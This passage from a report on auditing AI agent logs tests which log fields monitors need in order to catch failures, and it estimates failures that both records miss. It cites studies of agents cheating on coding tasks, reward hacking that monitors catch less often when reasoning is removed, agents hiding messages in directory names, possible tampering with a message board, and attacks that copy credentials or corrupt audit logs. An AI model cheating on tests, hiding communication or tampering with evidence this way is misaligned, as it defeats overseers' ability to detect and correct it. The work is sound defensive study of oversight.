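The company can also use the planted failures to find out which parts of the log it needs. It copies the records, deletes one field or event type from the copy, and reruns the same detectors to see which failures they no longer find. The agents don't have to repeat any work.

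*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested this on 312 artificial runs whose task was to update one particular record. In 216 of them, one component chose a reference to the wrong record, every later step followed that reference correctly, and a final check found that the wrong record had changed. These runs were built in pairs that ended the same way but had the error start in different components. Five language models were tested on whether they could identify which runs contained a fault and which step had introduced it.

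With the full trace, the models found the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When Zhu and Pu kept only the fields that map directly onto generic OpenTelemetry or OpenInference fields, the models still detected almost every failure (F1 of 99.5% to 100%) but found the right step at most 0.5% of the time. When the researchers instead deleted only the content of decisions, such as which reference a component had chosen, no model found the right step in any run. This field matters so much because, in the paired check, deleting it made the two records identical in all 108 pairs.

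The near-perfect detection is only partly reassuring because the traces included the result of a final check based on which record should have changed. In the invoice case both tasks passed, so there would be no failed check to notice. The experiment also used the same cautious selection of fields for both formats, so it is a poor guide to an OpenInference installation that keeps prompts and tool arguments.

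Some readers will name a cause even when the evidence can't support one. When a record fitted two possible origins, Zhu and Pu told five models to answer only if the evidence singled one out. This cut unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of the models, but the other two still named a single origin every time.

Written reasoning is another field that researchers have removed. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 runs in which agents had cheated on terminal tasks. They set a model judge to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs and gave it three versions of the cheating ones:

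| What the judge saw | Share of cheating runs caught |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of cheating | 62% |
| Only tool calls and their results | 44% |

These agents had instructions to cheat, and the first version of the runs still contained those instructions, so the judge had unusually clear text. Rewriting the runs didn't remove every clue. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used a model to search the rewritten runs and flagged 34.3% for still referring to the instructions, though they had tuned the search to flag too many rather than too few. Agents that cheat on their own initiative may leave fewer such clues.

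Belenky and colleagues also show how a deletion test can exaggerate a field's importance. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random cheating run above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their detector's AUC was 0.95 with reasoning and 0.62 without it. A second detector, trained on runs without reasoning, reached 0.76. Part of the first detector's drop therefore came from its reliance on text it no longer received. The company should retrain its detectors without a field before deciding to discard it.

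Leaving a model's internal probabilities out of the log may matter less than other omissions. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) predicted whether web agents would fail their tasks from what the agents wrote and did, how websites responded, and how consistently the agents answered repeated questions. These predictors matched or beat the best alternative, including methods that used internal probabilities, in all 15 comparisons on one benchmark and in 9 of 15 on another. This is encouraging for companies that rent a closed model, though predicting that a task will fail is different from finding a violation in a task that succeeded.

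Two practical problems remain:

- **Noise.** When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro on their traces a second time, 48% of its first choices changed, although its overall accuracy barely moved. The company should repeat each test before it blames a lost detection on a deleted field.
- **Redundant fields.** A file's path and its internal number may each be enough to identify it, so deleting either one does no harm while deleting both does. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Zhu and Pu's seven groups of fields allow 128 combinations, of which they tested 11.

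Merging two event types in a log can hide as much as deleting one. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) uses "mask" for cases where the observer knows that one of two events occurred but not which. OpenTelemetry's default settings mask A's script and A's note in this way.

The company may also not need to record some events all the time. In an example from *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010), an observer has to watch for a second event only after the first has occurred. Similarly, the company could start recording file openings when an agent first uses the shell, as long as the agent can open files only through the shell.

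### Estimating what two records both missed

Planted tests show how often the company finds failures it has staged. To estimate how many real failures it has missed, the company can compare two records that different software produced, such as the trajectory and the system calls that Bühler and colleagues collect.

Suppose reviewers find 20 real failures in the first record and 30 in the second, and 12 failures are in both lists. The second record contained 12 of the 20 failures in the first, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all failures, then 30 is 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ failures in the two lists and $m$ in both,

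$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 30}{12} = 50.$$

The reviewers have seen $20 + 30 - 12 = 38$ different failures, so they have probably missed about 12. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers this small, the total could be anywhere from the 38 already seen to about 61, based on a standard approximation for the sampling error.

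The method assumes that appearing in one record makes a failure neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. That assumption fails when both records miss the same kind of failure. Suppose agents also passed on payroll data 25 times through an outside service that neither record covers. The true total would be 75, but the records would still contain 20 and 30 failures, with 12 in both, and the estimate would still be 50. A milder version of this problem occurs when obvious failures appear in both records and subtle ones in neither.

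Belenky and colleagues provide a rare case in which the true total is known. Of 500 runs, 167 involved cheating. The detector that read everything found 143 of these, the one that didn't see the reasoning found 74, and 67 were found by both. From these counts, the formula gives about 158, which is 9 fewer than the true total. The estimate is quite close, but both detectors read records of the same tool calls, and neither could have found cheating that was missing from the dataset's labels.

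The estimate can also be too high. If the records specialise in different failures, they have few in common, and with only 3 shared failures the same lists would give a total of 200. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, found that agent records do specialise. They collected 4,047 sessions and tested ten detectors on the application's record (the tools on offer, the user's request and the transcript), on system calls, and on both. These are average AUC scores for four of their twelve kinds of attack:

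| Attack | Application record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool quietly copies credentials into a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| An attack corrupts the audit log | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Retrieved text manipulates the agent | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| An attack changes the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Copying credentials never appeared in the transcript, and the manipulative text caused no distinctive system calls. The audit-log row is based on only 11 attack sessions. The company should estimate each type of failure separately, and only if its paired tests have shown that type to be visible in both records. It also needs shared identifiers to match failures across the two lists. If reviewers fail to match 2 of the 12 failures that appear in both lists, the estimate rises from 50 to 60.

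King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if the evidence they had captured showed the attack's effect, so an attack that left no sign in either record couldn't count as a miss. Their results are good evidence for keeping both records, but they can't show how often both records miss an attack.

### Repairing the schema

Investigations will turn up gaps that the tests missed. Each time an investigator has to answer "unknown", the company can treat the answer as a defect in the schema, the list of events and fields that its log is supposed to contain. After the invoice case, a defect report might look like this:

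```
question   Where did the names in A's output come from?
answer     Unknown
missing    Files that scripts open
repair     Record file openings by every process in a run
test       Clean script and decoy script must leave different records
history    Runs before the repair stay "unknown"
owner      Head of finance systems
```

The test line matters most in the long run. If the company reruns the pair of scripts after every change to the agent software or logging library, it will notice when an upgrade drops the new field.

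The same practice would apply to METR's investigation, which couldn't rule out that agents had altered their message board before OpenAI copied it. The investigation lacked an earlier copy that the agents couldn't reach. With such a copy, the test would be to alter a decoy message and check that the copy exposes the change.

Jarmak recommends keeping an unchangeable source record and building other stores from it, each labelled with the schema version that produced it. When the schema changes, the company can rebuild its event tables from the source if the source contains the missing detail.

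Some gaps in a log aren't worth closing. Recording every web page that staff and agents read might answer one investigator's question but intrude too much on privacy. The company can then leave the gap open, but it should name the gap in its capability report and stop making claims that depend on the missing data. Without a limit like this, the company would add fields after every incident and never remove any. Deletion tests can suggest which fields to drop, but a field that isn't needed for any planted failure may still be needed to explain the next incident.

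### Failures that nobody thought to plant

One objection to these tests is that people can plant only failures they have imagined. Few companies would have planted a message in a directory name in a package cache before OpenAI's agents left messages there.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put a folder with the solution and the tests into each of 89 coding tasks and recorded every access to those files. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of its runs without a warning, and in none when the instructions told it not to use solution or test files. That is an improvement, but an agent that cheated without touching the folder would count as honest, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

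Results for one planted failure are also a poor guide to others. Roth and colleagues tried four models on two other cheating benchmarks. Every model cheated in 78% to 100% of the tasks on one benchmark and in at most 2% on the other. GLM-5.2, which cheated most often with the planted folder, cheated least often on the benchmark with the high rates.

The company can test a somewhat wider range of failures by planting them channel by channel instead of copying past incidents. It plants a message in every place where an agent can leave text, including file names and web addresses, and checks whether the log shows it. It can also ask people who don't know how the log works to design the failures. There is some evidence that detectors can cope with unfamiliar attacks. When King and colleagues left whole families of attacks out of training, their best detector still scored 0.92 on them. But the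 same researchers had designed all the families, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle attacks its builders hadn't thought of.

Keeping raw records is the best way to preserve evidence of failures that nobody has listed, but someone still needs a reason to search them. Open-ended review can provide one. Each month, a reviewer could read a few complete groups of runs, including some that passed every check, and note anything odd before consulting the list of categories. A sample this small will usually miss rare failures, but it may well catch a habit that many agents share, such as their use of the message board.

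Outsiders, such as the researchers who reconstructed the wiki exchange, look for different things and have less reason to accept the company's categories. But they depend on access, as METR did when OpenAI chose its first set of transcripts. If the company invites an auditor, it should let the auditor choose the search terms and draw a random sample from the source records, because runs the company selects will tend to have the same blind spots as its own reviews.
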